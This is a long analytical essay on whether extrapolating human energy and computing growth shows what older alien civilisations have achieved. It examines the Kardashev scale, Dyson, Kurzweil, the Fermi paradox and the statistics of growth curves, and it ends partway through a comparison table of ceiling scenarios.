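# Inferring what other civilisations have achieved by extrapolating technological growth

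## The argument and the growth curves it uses

Nobody has observed a civilisation beyond Earth, so people can only infer what such civilisations can do. One common method is to extend a trend from human history by thousands or millions of years and treat the result as the level that an older civilisation has reached.

The argument usually extrapolates energy use. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 trillion watts. Supply grew by 1.7% that year, and Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, fitted an average growth rate of 2.01% a year to the record from 1965 to 2024. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹³ times humanity's supply, which at 2% a year would match it in about 1,550 years. A civilisation that built its first engines a million years before we did has had more than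 600 times as long as it needed, so on this reasoning it now uses the full output of a star. That makes it "Type II" on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, likewise states that even at the most conservative growth rates, a civilisation moderately older than ours should have left traces that are easy to detect.

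### The premises

Spelled out, the inference has four premises.

1. Age: some civilisations are far older than ours.
2. Likeness: their technology grows as ours has.
3. Continuation: nothing ends that growth before it reaches the level in question, whether collapse, limits or a choice to stop.
4. Room: physics and resources allow that level.

If all four hold, some of those civilisations have reached the level. The level can be a star's output, as above, or a population, an amount of computing, or an ability such as travel between stars.

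Assuming that growth continues to a given level already implies that physics allows that level. It still helps to treat the two assumptions separately, because they need different evidence. Thermodynamics can settle whether a level is possible. Whether a civilisation would keep growing until it reached that level is a question about history and behaviour, and most of the disagreement is about this.

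Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, defend the premise that growth continues. Living things reproduce, so their numbers can grow exponentially until something limits them, and a species that can leave its planet can overcome any local shortage by collecting more energy elsewhere. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of intelligent life as life that can overcome local shortages by applying energy, and they accept that their search would miss any other kind. The premise can also be defended with Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that every important capability will be attained as long as research does not effectively cease. However, *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) points out that talk of Type II civilisations rests mainly on assuming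 a fixed growth rate in energy use. Humanity could instead settle at a population and an energy use well below Type I, which is about a planet's worth of power.

The conclusion requires only some civilisations to keep growing. Wright and colleagues take up the astrophysicist Michael Hart's 1975 point that an explanation based on alien habits, such as a lack of interest in space, has to cover every species in the Galaxy at every stage of its history. They call the failure to notice this the "monocultural fallacy". If 1,000 older civilisations each had an independent 1% chance of growing all the way, the chance that at least one did so would be above 99.99%.

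The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the civilisations' outcomes are independent. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that technology has a ceiling set by what scientific knowledge allows anyone to do with matter, and that the Galaxy's civilisations all sit on a plateau near it. Such a ceiling would limit all 1,000 at once, so their number would not help the argument. A common physical limit is therefore a much stronger objection than a common habit. The bolder conclusion, that a typical older civilisation has reached the level, requires premises 2 to 4 to hold for most civilisations rather than for a few.

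### The Fermi paradox

The argument also runs backwards. That takes one more premise:

5. Visibility: if a civilisation had reached that level, astronomers on Earth would see signs of it.

Astronomers have found no such signs. At least one of the five premises is therefore false, though the logic alone does not identify which.

This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the conflict between arguments that other civilisations should be common and visible and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everyone?" R. H. Gray objected in 2015 that Fermi had doubted only the feasibility of interstellar travel, and that the problem is not a paradox. In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), Ćirković replies that the name has no bearing on the problem. He prefers a more general statement, the "Great Silence", which is that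 the lack of any detectable trace of other civilisations is incompatible with there being many of them and with "conventional assumptions about their capacities". Those assumptions are largely premises 2 to 4. Ćirković lists the exponential growth of Earth's technology among the developments that have made the paradox worse, with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) as the main example.

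Hart sorted the possible explanations for why we see no extraterrestrials into four groups, which roughly match the premises they deny. Interstellar travel may be infeasible (room), extraterrestrials may lack the interest or organisation to come (likeness or continuation), they may not have had time (age), or they may have come without anyone noticing (visibility). Hart rejected all four and concluded that the Galaxy holds no other civilisation, which is the most direct way to deny premise 1. The physicist Frank Tipler reached the same conclusion in 1980.

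Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, think that Hart and Tipler reached their conclusion too quickly, because astronomers have barely begun a systematic search for probes or for traces of past visits. This objection is fair for small probes in the solar system but weaker against the energy version of the argument, because energy use ends as waste heat, which a civilisation cannot hide by staying silent. Wright and colleagues chose to look for heat because the method assumes little beyond the conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics and no travel much faster than light.

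In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) repair the argument differently. They write the paradox as a syllogism: if extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here; if they are here, humans have probably observed them; humans have not; so extraterrestrials do not exist. They trace the first premise to Hart, who expected extraterrestrials to settle the Galaxy as humans settled the Earth, which tacitly assumes exponential growth. With that assumption stated, the syllogism excludes only fast-growing civilisations, and slow-growing or collapsed ones may exist unseen. They add that even this narrower conclusion is not certain, since nobody can prove that no trace has reached us.

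### The age gap

Premise 1 combines a claim that other civilisations exist with a claim about their age. Astronomy tells us little about whether they exist. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, estimate that the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets, but the published guesses they cite for the fraction with a civilisation range from one in 100,000 to less than one in 10³⁰. The Galaxy would have 10,000 civilisations today under the highest guess and only ours under the lowest.

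The evidence on age is much better. The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old, while human industry is less than 270 years old if we accept Corbet's starting date of about 1760. Other civilisations could therefore have started long before ours, and Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, estimates how long. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five small, probably rocky planets, so rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species, the first civilisations could have appeared 6.5 billion years ago. Kipping considers this estimate cautious because Kepler-444 is unlikely to be the oldest such system and Earth is unlikely to have been the fastest planet to produce a technological species.

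If starting dates are spread evenly over those 6.5 billion years, only about one in 6,500 of the civilisations that have already started did so within the last million years. The others, if they survived, have had more than a million years to develop. The calculation is crude, but no plausible change to it would produce many civilisations within a few centuries of our own stage.

Typical planets also have a head start on Earth. Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, calculated that the average Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star is 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years old, 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and that about 74% of such planets are older than ours. Behroozi and Peeples get a similar result, with Earth forming after 80% of the Earth-like planets that now exist. They warn that Earth's late formation is no evidence about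 what life needs, because any species that evolves quickly compared with the rate at which its galaxy makes stars will find that most existing planets are older than its own. This doesn't affect premise 1, because the older planets exist whatever the reason.

The claim that a typical planet has a long head start on Earth holds for the Milky Way and its surroundings but not for the observable universe as a whole. Light from remote galaxies left them long ago, so we see them as they were when their planets were young. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) puts the mean age of rocky planets across the observable universe at about 1.7 billion years, almost 3 billion years less than Earth's. The large number of planets partly makes up for this. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* that our past light cone (the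 region from which light has had time to reach us) contains around 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, of which a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours.

*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) gives a further reason to expect that any civilisation humanity detects will be older than ours. A long-lived civilisation is more likely than a short-lived one to exist at the same time as its observers, just as very old trees make up a larger share of the trees standing in a forest than of all the trees that ever sprout. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the detected civilisation is more likely to be older than ours than younger, provided the average lifetime could be as much as 2.7 times our present age. That is only about 270 years, counting from the first radio transmissions a century ago. The result applies only to civilisations that humanity detects, so it is not evidence that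 undetected ones are old or numerous.

The gap matters because the projected growth is fast by comparison. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) finds that moving from one Kardashev type to the next takes roughly 1,000 years. Spreading through the Galaxy would take longer, 1 to 100 million years on the estimates that Haqq-Misra and Baum cite, but the Galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

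### Four growth curves

"Grows as ours has" is ambiguous until someone specifies a curve. Four curves are common in this literature. Here P is the quantity, P₀ is its starting value and t is the number of years since the start.

- Linear growth adds a fixed amount b each year: P = P₀ + bt.
- Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage r each year, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals: P = P₀(1 + r)ᵗ.
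- Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling K, and levels off: P = K / (1 + (K/P₀ − 1)e⁻ᵏᵗ), where k is close to the growth rate far below the ceiling.
- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that itself rises, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T: P = P₀T / (T − t).

In the table, all four curves start at 1 and grow by exactly 2% in the first year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

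| Curve | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.02 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 21 |
| Logistic | 1.02 | 1.22 | 2.51 | 5.01 | 9.01 | 10 |
| Exponential | 1.02 | 1.22 | 2.69 | 7.24 | 52.5 | 398 million |
| Hyperbolic | 1.02 | 1.24 | 51 | none (infinite in year 51) | none | none |

After ten years the curves are almost the same. After fifty years the hyperbolic curve is far above the others, but the linear, logistic and exponential values are still within a factor of 1.4 of one another. By year 1,000 the exponential value is nearly 20 million times the linear one.

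The real record has the same problem. Gurovich fitted both a straight line and an exponential curve to sixty years of world energy data, and each accounts for 98.7% of the variation. The line adds 2.44 × 10¹¹ watts a year. Extended, it reaches the Sun's output after 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. A civilisation a million years further along that line would have about 12,000 times humanity's power, which is still less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The age gap alone is therefore not enough to reach a star's output, so premise 2 has to mean growth by a percentage.

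### How long a given rise takes

For exponential growth the time to multiply by a factor F follows in three steps. Set P₀(1 + r)ᵗ equal to F × P₀. Cancel P₀, which leaves (1 + r)ᵗ = F. Take logarithms of both sides and divide:

t = ln F / ln(1 + r)

At 2% growth a year, doubling (F = 2) takes 35 years. Reaching the Sun's output requires F = 2 × 10¹³. The natural logarithm of that is 30.6, and dividing by ln 1.02 = 0.0198 gives the 1,550 years quoted at the start, or about 44 doublings.

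Because F enters only through its logarithm, the time required depends only weakly on the size of the target. A target a million times larger adds about 700 years, and a tenfold error in humanity's present power shifts the date by 116 years. The growth rate matters more. At 1% a year the time is about 3,080 years, and at 0.1% about 30,600. But a civilisation averaging only 0.003% a year, too slow for anyone living through it to notice, would still reach the target in a million years. This is why people who make the argument worry so little about the exact rate. A long timescale does not help, however, if growth stops altogether or setbacks cancel the gains.

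### Curves, projections and forecasts

A growth curve describes past growth, such as the fitted 2.01% annual rise in humanity's energy use between 1965 and 2024. A projection extends the curve beyond the data. If this one continued, humanity's power use would match the Sun's output around the year 3547. A forecast gives a probability, such as the chance that humanity will command that much power by the year 4000.

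Gurovich points out that any exponential curve reaches any finite level at some date, so the year it crosses that level follows from the assumed rate and "is not a prediction in any falsifiable sense". Gurovich expects the exponential to fail, because waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable first, and because growth on a finite base of resources must level off, so the exponential is only the early part of a logistic curve.

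The argument about older civilisations needs a forecast, but its users usually have only a projection. Premise 3 fills the gap by assuming that the trend continues. If the trend has a 95% chance of continuing through each of the 44 doublings, its chance of continuing through all of them is about 10%. If the chance at each doubling is 99%, the overall chance is 64%. The sixty years of energy data that produced the curve span barely two doublings, far too few to tell 95% from 99%.

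## The projections made by Dyson, Kardashev and Kurzweil

Three well-known projections quantify the argument. Freeman Dyson in 1960 and Nikolai Kardashev in 1964 extrapolated humanity's energy use, and Ray Kurzweil extrapolated its computing power in essays of 2001 and 2008. All three projections reach the scale of a star or solar system in at most a few thousand years and assume that nothing stops the growth before then.

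### Dyson's artificial biosphere

In June 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, that astronomers look for other civilisations by the heat they give off. Radio astronomers had just begun to listen for signals, and a search for heat would work even if nobody was sending signals.

Dyson began with premise 1. Industry develops very quickly compared with the life of a star, so any beings we observe have almost certainly existed for millions of years and are far ahead of us. He then took it as "a reasonable working hypothesis" that they have expanded to their Malthusian limits, where a shortage of resources stops population and industry from growing. To estimate these limits, he used our solar system as a model and compared the resources humanity had in 1960 with what it could conceivably obtain.

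- Matter: humanity was drawing on the Earth's biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms. Jupiter has a mass of 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, which is 4 × 10¹⁰ times as much.
- Energy: humanity's supply was 10¹³ watts on what Dyson called a generous estimate. The Sun's output is 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 4 × 10¹³ times as much.

Dyson used a factor of 10¹², which lies between these two, for population and industry as a whole. He estimated that this growth would take about 3,000 years at an average of 1% a year. The formula from the previous section gives 27.6 / 0.00995, or 2,780 years. The choice of factor makes little difference, since growth by the matter factor would take about 2,450 years and growth by the energy factor about 3,150.

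He also checked that the project was not absurd as engineering. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would make a shell two to three metres thick. Dyson thought people could live comfortably on such a shell and that it could hold the machinery needed to use the sunlight falling on its inner side. Later writers use the term Dyson sphere for a shell or swarm of structures that captures most of a star's light and re-emits it as infrared heat.

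Dyson found it remarkable that the time needed for expansion, the mass of Jupiter, the Sun's output and the thickness of a habitable shell were consistent with one another. This agreement supports premise 4, that there is room for this much growth. It has no bearing on premise 3, because a solar system can contain enough matter for a shell whether or not anyone builds one.

Dyson assumed that growth would continue. He wrote that, "barring accidents", Malthusian pressures will ultimately drive an intelligent species to use its resources for something like an artificial biosphere around its star, so any intelligent species should be found living in one within a few thousand years of starting to industrialise. By "barring accidents" he set collapse aside, and by appealing to Malthusian pressure he ruled out a choice to stop growing. He gave no evidence on either point, and the growth has to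 last through about 40 doublings of 70 years each.

Dyson was more cautious at the start of the report than at the end. Before giving any figures, he said he was not arguing that this would happen in our system, only that "this is what may have happened in other systems". A few paragraphs later, he wrote that one should expect it of "any intelligent species". The weaker claim, that some civilisations might have built such shells, is enough to justify a search, which was Dyson's purpose. Drawing a conclusion from a search that finds nothing requires the stronger claim.

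### Kardashev's three types

Kardashev, a radio astronomer, came to energy use from a question about radio. Nielsen, who went back to the 1964 paper for the website Centauri Dreams, explains that Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a transmitter would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it from another star system. The answer was far more than humanity could supply, so Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they command:

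- Type I: a level close to that of the Earth in 1964, at 4 × 10¹² watts.
- Type II: a civilisation that can harness the energy of its own star, at 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III: a civilisation with energy on the scale of its own galaxy, at 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

Type II and III civilisations could transmit signals that a Type I civilisation like ours could receive. To show that such power levels were possible, Kardashev calculated when humanity would reach them if its power consumption grew by 1% a year, a rate that Gurovich calls conservative. The calculation depends only on this rate and on the ratios of Type II and Type III power to the starting power, which are 10¹⁴ and 10²⁵.

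| Level | Factor over 1964 | Kardashev's figure | Recomputed at 1% | Recomputed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type II | 10¹⁴ | 3,200 years | 3,240 years | 1,630 years |
| Type III | 10²⁵ | 5,800 years | 5,785 years | 2,910 years |

Kardashev's arithmetic is right, and doubling the growth rate roughly halves the times, but the Type III date is impossible. Gray (2021), in *How Far Can Civilization Go?*, calls it "almost certainly wrong" because parts of the Galaxy are tens of thousands of light years away, and a civilisation would have to travel faster than light to use their stars in time. In 5,800 years light travels only 5,800 light years, and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Growth of 2% a year makes the problem worse because the date comes sooner.

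So growth at 1% a year has to end between Type II and Type III, even if the civilisation never collapses or chooses to stop. This does little harm to the wider argument about older civilisations, since the oldest have had time to cross the Galaxy at far lower speeds. But it shows that a growth curve can give a precise date for something that cannot happen, and that the formula alone does not reveal the error.

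The Type II date does not have this flaw, but it depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) used world energy data from 1980 to 2007, when growth averaged 1.89% a year, to project that humanity would reach Type II in 3652. The date moves to 2873 if the rate is one standard deviation higher (3.62%) and to 21272 if it is one standard deviation lower (0.16%). This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because the standard deviation measures variation between single years, and the average over many years varies much less.

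### Kardashev's defence of continued growth

Kardashev ended the 1964 paper by calling his estimates "of no more than a tentative nature". He defended the continuation assumption at more length in a chapter of Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a Soviet volume first published in Russian in 1969. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had suggested four ways in which civilisations might end: the destruction of all life, the destruction of intelligent life, degeneration, and loss of interest. Kardashev accepted that these dangers matter to every civilisation at some stage, but saw no proof that every civilisation must succumb to them.

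He also had a reason to expect unlimited growth. He defined a civilisation as a highly stable state of matter that gathers and analyses information to obtain as much further information as it can. By that definition, a civilisation would stop developing only if it ran out of things to learn in every field, which he thought very unlikely. But this argument is about information, and a civilisation could presumably go on learning without using a star's output. The definition also makes the wish to continue part of what counts as a civilisation, much as Wright and colleagues make it part of what counts as intelligent life.

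Kardashev saw that continued growth leads to the Fermi paradox, and he offered two possible explanations. Either astronomers' evidence that other civilisations are absent is wrong, or "some fundamental factor" slows the development of every civilisation. He preferred the first explanation, and estimated that sky surveys had covered only about 11% of the useful electromagnetic spectrum. The second would be a common cause, like the technological ceiling that Corbet proposes, and would make premise 3 fail for every civilisation.

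Kaplan's introduction to the same book contains an objection to the 3,200-year projection. He writes that an extrapolation is valid for at most about as long as the record behind it, and usually for much less. Industry was about 200 years old when Kardashev wrote, so Kaplan's rule would allow a forecast to about 2160 at most. Kaplan concludes that forecasts of the Earth's growth can contribute almost nothing to the study of civilisations millions of years old. He hopes instead for general laws of how intelligent societies develop, which nobody has found.

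### How Type I changed its meaning

Under Kardashev's definition, humanity was a Type I civilisation in 1964, and it now uses nearly five times the Type I level of power. In most accounts today, humanity has not yet reached Type I. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* describes Type I as the ability to use all the energy that can be generated on a planet, which writers usually simplify to all the light that reaches the planet from its star.

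The astronomer Carl Sagan began the change by putting Type I near 10¹⁶ watts, 2,500 times higher than Kardashev had. Ćirković (2016), in a review of the scale, quotes Sagan's 1973 remark that the gap between one type and the next is "a factor of about ten billion in each instance". That fits Sagan's value for Type I but not Kardashev's figures, in which Type II is 100 trillion times Type I and Type III is 100 billion times Type II. Sagan described his Type I figure as power used for interstellar communication and did not mention sunlight.

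Nielsen traces Kardashev's scale through later books. In 2001, David Lamb kept a figure close to Kardashev's but gave Type I civilisations the power to restructure entire planets. George Basalla wrote in 2006 that the Earth falls short of Type I because its inhabitants cannot capture all the sunlight that reaches it. In 2008, Michio Kaku defined Type I as using all that sunlight, and added control of the weather and earthquakes. Nielsen accepts extending the scale but objects to presenting the extensions as Kardashev's own claims.

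The three meanings give very different dates. The table starts from the present supply of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

| Meaning of Type I | Power | Time at 1% | Time at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's level in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² W | already passed | already passed |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10¹⁶ W | 630 years | 316 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W | 917 years | 461 years |

A claim that other civilisations "must have reached Type I" is therefore trivial or ambitious depending on which book's definition the writer uses. The definition of Type II is more consistent, but still somewhat ambiguous. Ćirković points out that most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, so a civilisation could capture all the light of one of them and still fall short of 4 × 10²⁶ watts. He therefore advises against taking the figures literally.

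### The decimal scale

Sagan also proposed decimals. Type 1.0 is 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 is 10¹⁷, and so on, with each tenth of a type standing for a tenfold rise in power. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives the formula now in use, where P is power in watts:

K = (1/10) log₁₀(P / 10⁶)

Humanity used 1.90 × 10¹³ watts in 2018. Dividing by 10⁶ gives 1.90 × 10⁷, which has a base-10 logarithm of 7.28. A tenth of that is 0.728, the Earth's position on the Kardashev scale and the value that Centauri Dreams reports from a study by Jiang and colleagues. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would take more than 500 times as much power.

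Gray extends the Kardashev scale in both directions. Type 0 is one megawatt, roughly the muscle power of a few blue whales, and Type 4 is 10⁴⁶ watts, roughly the power of all the stars in the observable universe. Humanity was at 0.58 on this scale in 1800, 0.61 in 1900 and 0.72 in 2015.

Because the scale is logarithmic, steady exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. At 1% a year, K rises by 0.1 every 231 years, whatever its starting value. Growth in Gray's own figures is uneven, although the scale makes a steady climb easy to imagine. The rise of 0.03 during the nineteenth century corresponds to growth of about 0.7% a year, and the rise of 0.11 between 1900 and 2015 to about 2.2%.

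The scale does not depend on any of these projections. Ćirković stresses that Kardashev meant it as a practical guide to what astronomers might detect. Astronomers could sensibly look for a Type II civilisation even if growth curves gave no reason to expect one. Growth matters only for estimating how many civilisations have reached each type. Ćirković notes that such an estimate requires both the rise in energy use and the available resources to be typical of the universe at large (premises 2 and 4). He too expects humanity to reach Type I soon in astronomical terms, "barring a global catastrophe". Like Dyson half a century earlier, he gives no probability for this exception.

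### Kurzweil's curve for computing

In *SETI*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2008) reasons from computing power instead of energy. He was answering the question of what he had changed his mind about. He had once agreed with many supporters of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that the universe holds millions of technological civilisations.

Kurzweil multiplies two trends. Over the twentieth century, the computing that a thousand dollars could buy rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁸ calculations per second, and the capital devoted to computing rose from about a million dollars to a trillion. Together, these raised the world's total from 10⁻² to 10¹⁷ calculations per second, compared with 10²⁶ for all human brains. He expects about 10⁶⁹ by the end of the twenty-first century. He concludes that only about 250 years will pass between the age of mounted messengers and the time when humanity has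 filled the whole solar system with "sublimely intelligent processes".

Most of Kurzweil's projected increase comes from expecting growth to speed up. The rise from 10⁻² to 10¹⁷ over the twentieth century is growth of about 55% a year, or a doubling every 19 months. The projected rise from 10¹⁷ to 10⁶⁹ over the next hundred years requires a doubling every seven months. If the twentieth-century rate continued, the total in 2100 would be 10³⁶, which is 10³³ times less than Kurzweil's figure.

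In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains why he expects this. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this pattern double exponential growth. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, as in hyperbolic growth, but the projected value stays finite at every date.

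The same essay has an answer to each of the three things that could end growth:

- Limits: each method of computing grows until it is exhausted, and then another replaces it. Moore's law was the fifth such method, after mechanical, relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 without ending the trend.
- Choice: intelligent machines are so valuable that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop building them.
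- Collapse: he takes the dangers of engineered diseases and self-replicating machines seriously, but expects constructive uses to dominate.

The first answer is the best supported, since it describes what had already happened several times. But this history shows only that the limits of any single method have not yet stopped the growth of computing. Dyson at least compared his expansion with the matter and energy in a solar system. Kurzweil made no such comparison for his figure of 10⁶⁹ calculations per second, and supposed that a sufficiently intelligent civilisation would find a way round the speed of light if one exists.

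### The same premises and opposite conclusions

Kurzweil applies the growth curve to other civilisations. In the 2001 essay he argues that a civilisation that reaches our level of radio technology becomes Type II within a century, or two at the most, and then spreads at close to the speed of light. If millions of such civilisations had arisen over billions of years, many would have done this long ago. Astronomers have not noticed them, so in 2008 he concludes that "they don't exist".

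Dyson and Kurzweil both expect other species to grow as humans have (premise 2) and to keep growing until they have transformed a planetary system (premise 3). Any old civilisations would therefore have done this already. Dyson supposed that such civilisations might exist and worked out what they would look like. Kurzweil added premise 5, that we would notice them. Since we have not, he concluded that they are absent. Both arguments are valid. Kurzweil was sure enough of continued growth to give up premise 1, but a reader who is less sure could give up premise 3 instead and still believe that other civilisations exist.

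Kurzweil argues against that alternative much as Hart did, finding it incredible that every one of billions of civilisations destroyed itself or decided to keep quiet. Like Hart's argument, his works only if the civilisations' fates are independent. It also assumes that we could detect the civilisations that survived, but the evidence he cited in 2001 was the failure of radio searches, which would miss a Dyson sphere that sent no radio signals.

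Kurzweil admits that humanity seems very unlikely to be the first technological civilisation. He answers that our existence is already improbable, since it needed physical laws that allow life, and that we would not be here to notice otherwise. His own premises allow a better reply. If old civilisations take over all the matter they reach, a young species can arise only where they have not arrived, so every young species will find its surroundings empty. But that reply explains the emptiness just as well if older civilisations exist farther away. Kurzweil considers the possibility that they "haven't gotten here yet", but says only that searches would fail in that case too.

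The difference between Dyson's 3,000 years and Kurzweil's 250 hardly matters compared with a million-year head start. Even if Kurzweil were wrong about acceleration, the inference about other civilisations would still hold, because growth at Dyson's 1% is enough. An argument that growth tends to stop would undermine both projections.

### Aaronson's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes an argument of that second kind in *The Singularity Is Far*. (The "singularity" is Kurzweil's name for a time when technology changes too fast for unaided humans to follow.) Aaronson accepts that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve or something like it. He objects that Kurzweil expects present trends to run almost without interruption until they meet fundamental physical limits. Instead of Kurzweil's "steady march of progress interrupted by occasional hiccups",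 Aaronson sees a few improbable victories that human malice and stupidity could undo, as they undid many ancient civilisations. This time the damage could be worldwide and leave no survivors to start again. He adds that progress in transport and energy already seemed to have slowed.

Aaronson concedes that temperament influences his view as much as it influences Kurzweil's opposite one. In the post he guessed, if forced to, that human-level artificial intelligence would take many more centuries or millennia, and progress since then has made that estimate look far too long. But fast progress in computing does not answer his main objection, which concerns whether a civilisation survives long enough to reach the limits.

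The objection is serious for humanity, because we have only one history and one disaster could end it. It has less force against a claim about thousands of civilisations, unless something ends them all. Aaronson describes such a case, in which civilisations everywhere grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets and die out. Half of all the people ever born in such a civilisation would be born during its last doubling, so most would live close to the end, in a world that looked crowded and successful. Anyone then who fitted a curve to the past would see growth in every period on record. Aaronson offers no evidence that civilisations do end this way, and Kurzweil could reply only that such a uniform outcome is hard to believe.

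## What one short record shows about the future and about others

Dyson, Kardashev and Kurzweil all drew their curves from the history of one planet. To support premise 2, that other civilisations' technology grows as ours has, that history must show where humanity is heading, because nobody can claim that others follow our curve without knowing which curve it is. It must also be representative of what happens elsewhere.

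### Sixty years of energy data

Gurovich tested how much the record shows about humanity's own course. The 2.01% rate comes from 60 annual figures, which run from 4.95 trillion watts (terawatts, or TW) in 1965 to 20.16 TW in 2024. Gurovich tried the straight line, the best-fitting exponential, and Kardashev's exponential at 1% a year.

Starting from the 1965 figure, growth of 1% a year gives 8.9 TW for 2024, less than half the true value. The best-fitting rate has a 95% interval of 1.94% to 2.08%. This does little to weaken Kardashev's argument, since he chose 1% to be cautious. Gurovich points out that Kardashev's 1964 paper also cites a forecast of 3 to 4% a year for the following sixty years.

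The data don't show whether the line or the 2% exponential is the better model. Gurovich compared them using WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new data of the same kind. The line did better by 5.5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 18 points. Yet the line would take a trillion times as long as the exponential to reach the Sun's output.

More data would show fairly soon which curve fits better. If both start from 20.16 TW in 2024, the line gives about 26.5 TW in 2050 and the exponential about 34 TW. The evidence is mixed for now. The line implies that supply was growing by 1.2% a year in 2024 and the exponential implies 2.0%, and the Energy Institute's figure for 2025 was between them, at 1.7%.

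The interval around 2.01% is also too narrow. Gurovich warns that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so 60 annual figures contain less information than 60 independent measurements would. The rate also depends on how energy is counted. Some statistics count nuclear and renewable electricity as the amount of fossil fuel it replaces, which lowers Gurovich's growth rate to 1.85%, outside the interval. The end points alone give a higher rate, because a rise from 4.95 to 20.16 TW in 59 years averages 2.4% a year. The fitted rate is probably lower because growth was slower in recent years than in the early ones, and the fit minimises errors in watts, which gives the large recent figures more influence.

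The title of Gurovich's paper, "Statistical Falsification of Exponential Energy Growth", overstates its results. The statistics exclude only exponential growth at 1%. Growth at 2% ties with a straight line, which is not evidence against it, yet Gurovich goes on to treat energy growth as slower than exponential and Type II as out of reach. Gurovich also argues that an exponential, which always rises, cannot reproduce the falls in energy supply in years such as 2009 and 2020, but neither can an upward-sloping line. The paper's real case against the exponential is that waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable, and that argument does not use the 60 figures.

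The other weak part is the scale that Gurovich proposes in place of Kardashev's. It divides the world's energy supply by Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of trial calculations per second made by the computers that secure the currency. The result is the energy per calculation, and a lower figure means a more advanced civilisation. Between 2009 and 2024 this ratio fell by 14 orders of magnitude while the energy supply changed by only about 30%, so the scale tracks almost entirely the growth of Bitcoin mining. The energy supply includes what people use for heating, transport and farming, so the ratio could approach its physical minimum only if nearly all the world's energy went into mining. Gurovich accepts that dividing by another measure of computing would give a different history.

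### Why a ceiling is invisible early on

The main problem, which better statistics would not solve, is that growth towards a distant ceiling looks just like growth without one. Suppose a civilisation's power use starts at 20 TW and grows continuously at 2% a year, so that P = 20e^(0.02t). A second civilisation has the same starting level and underlying rate but a ceiling of 2,000 TW, so its power use follows the logistic curve P = 2,000 / (1 + 99e^(−0.02t)). A ceiling of this size is plausible because Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, estimated that humanity could safely release at most 2,100 TW of heat on Earth.

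After 60 years the first civilisation uses 66.4 TW and the second 64.9 TW, a gap of 2.3%. Gurovich puts the uncertainty in real energy figures at 1 to 2% since 2000 and 5 to 10% before 1980.

The second civilisation's position is worse than this comparison suggests, because its statisticians have no unlimited curve to compare with their own. They would fit an exponential to their data. A curve growing exponentially at 1.96% a year matches their true logistic curve at the start and at year 60, and stays within 0.4% of it in between. They would report steady growth of 1.96% with a very small margin of error and see no sign of the ceiling in the fit.

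The table continues both cases and adds a third civilisation with a ceiling of 200,000 TW, slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2,000 TW | Ceiling of 200,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66.4 TW | 64.9 TW | 66.4 TW |
| 120 | 220 TW | 200 TW | 220 TW |
| 250 | 2,970 TW | 1,200 TW | 2,930 TW |
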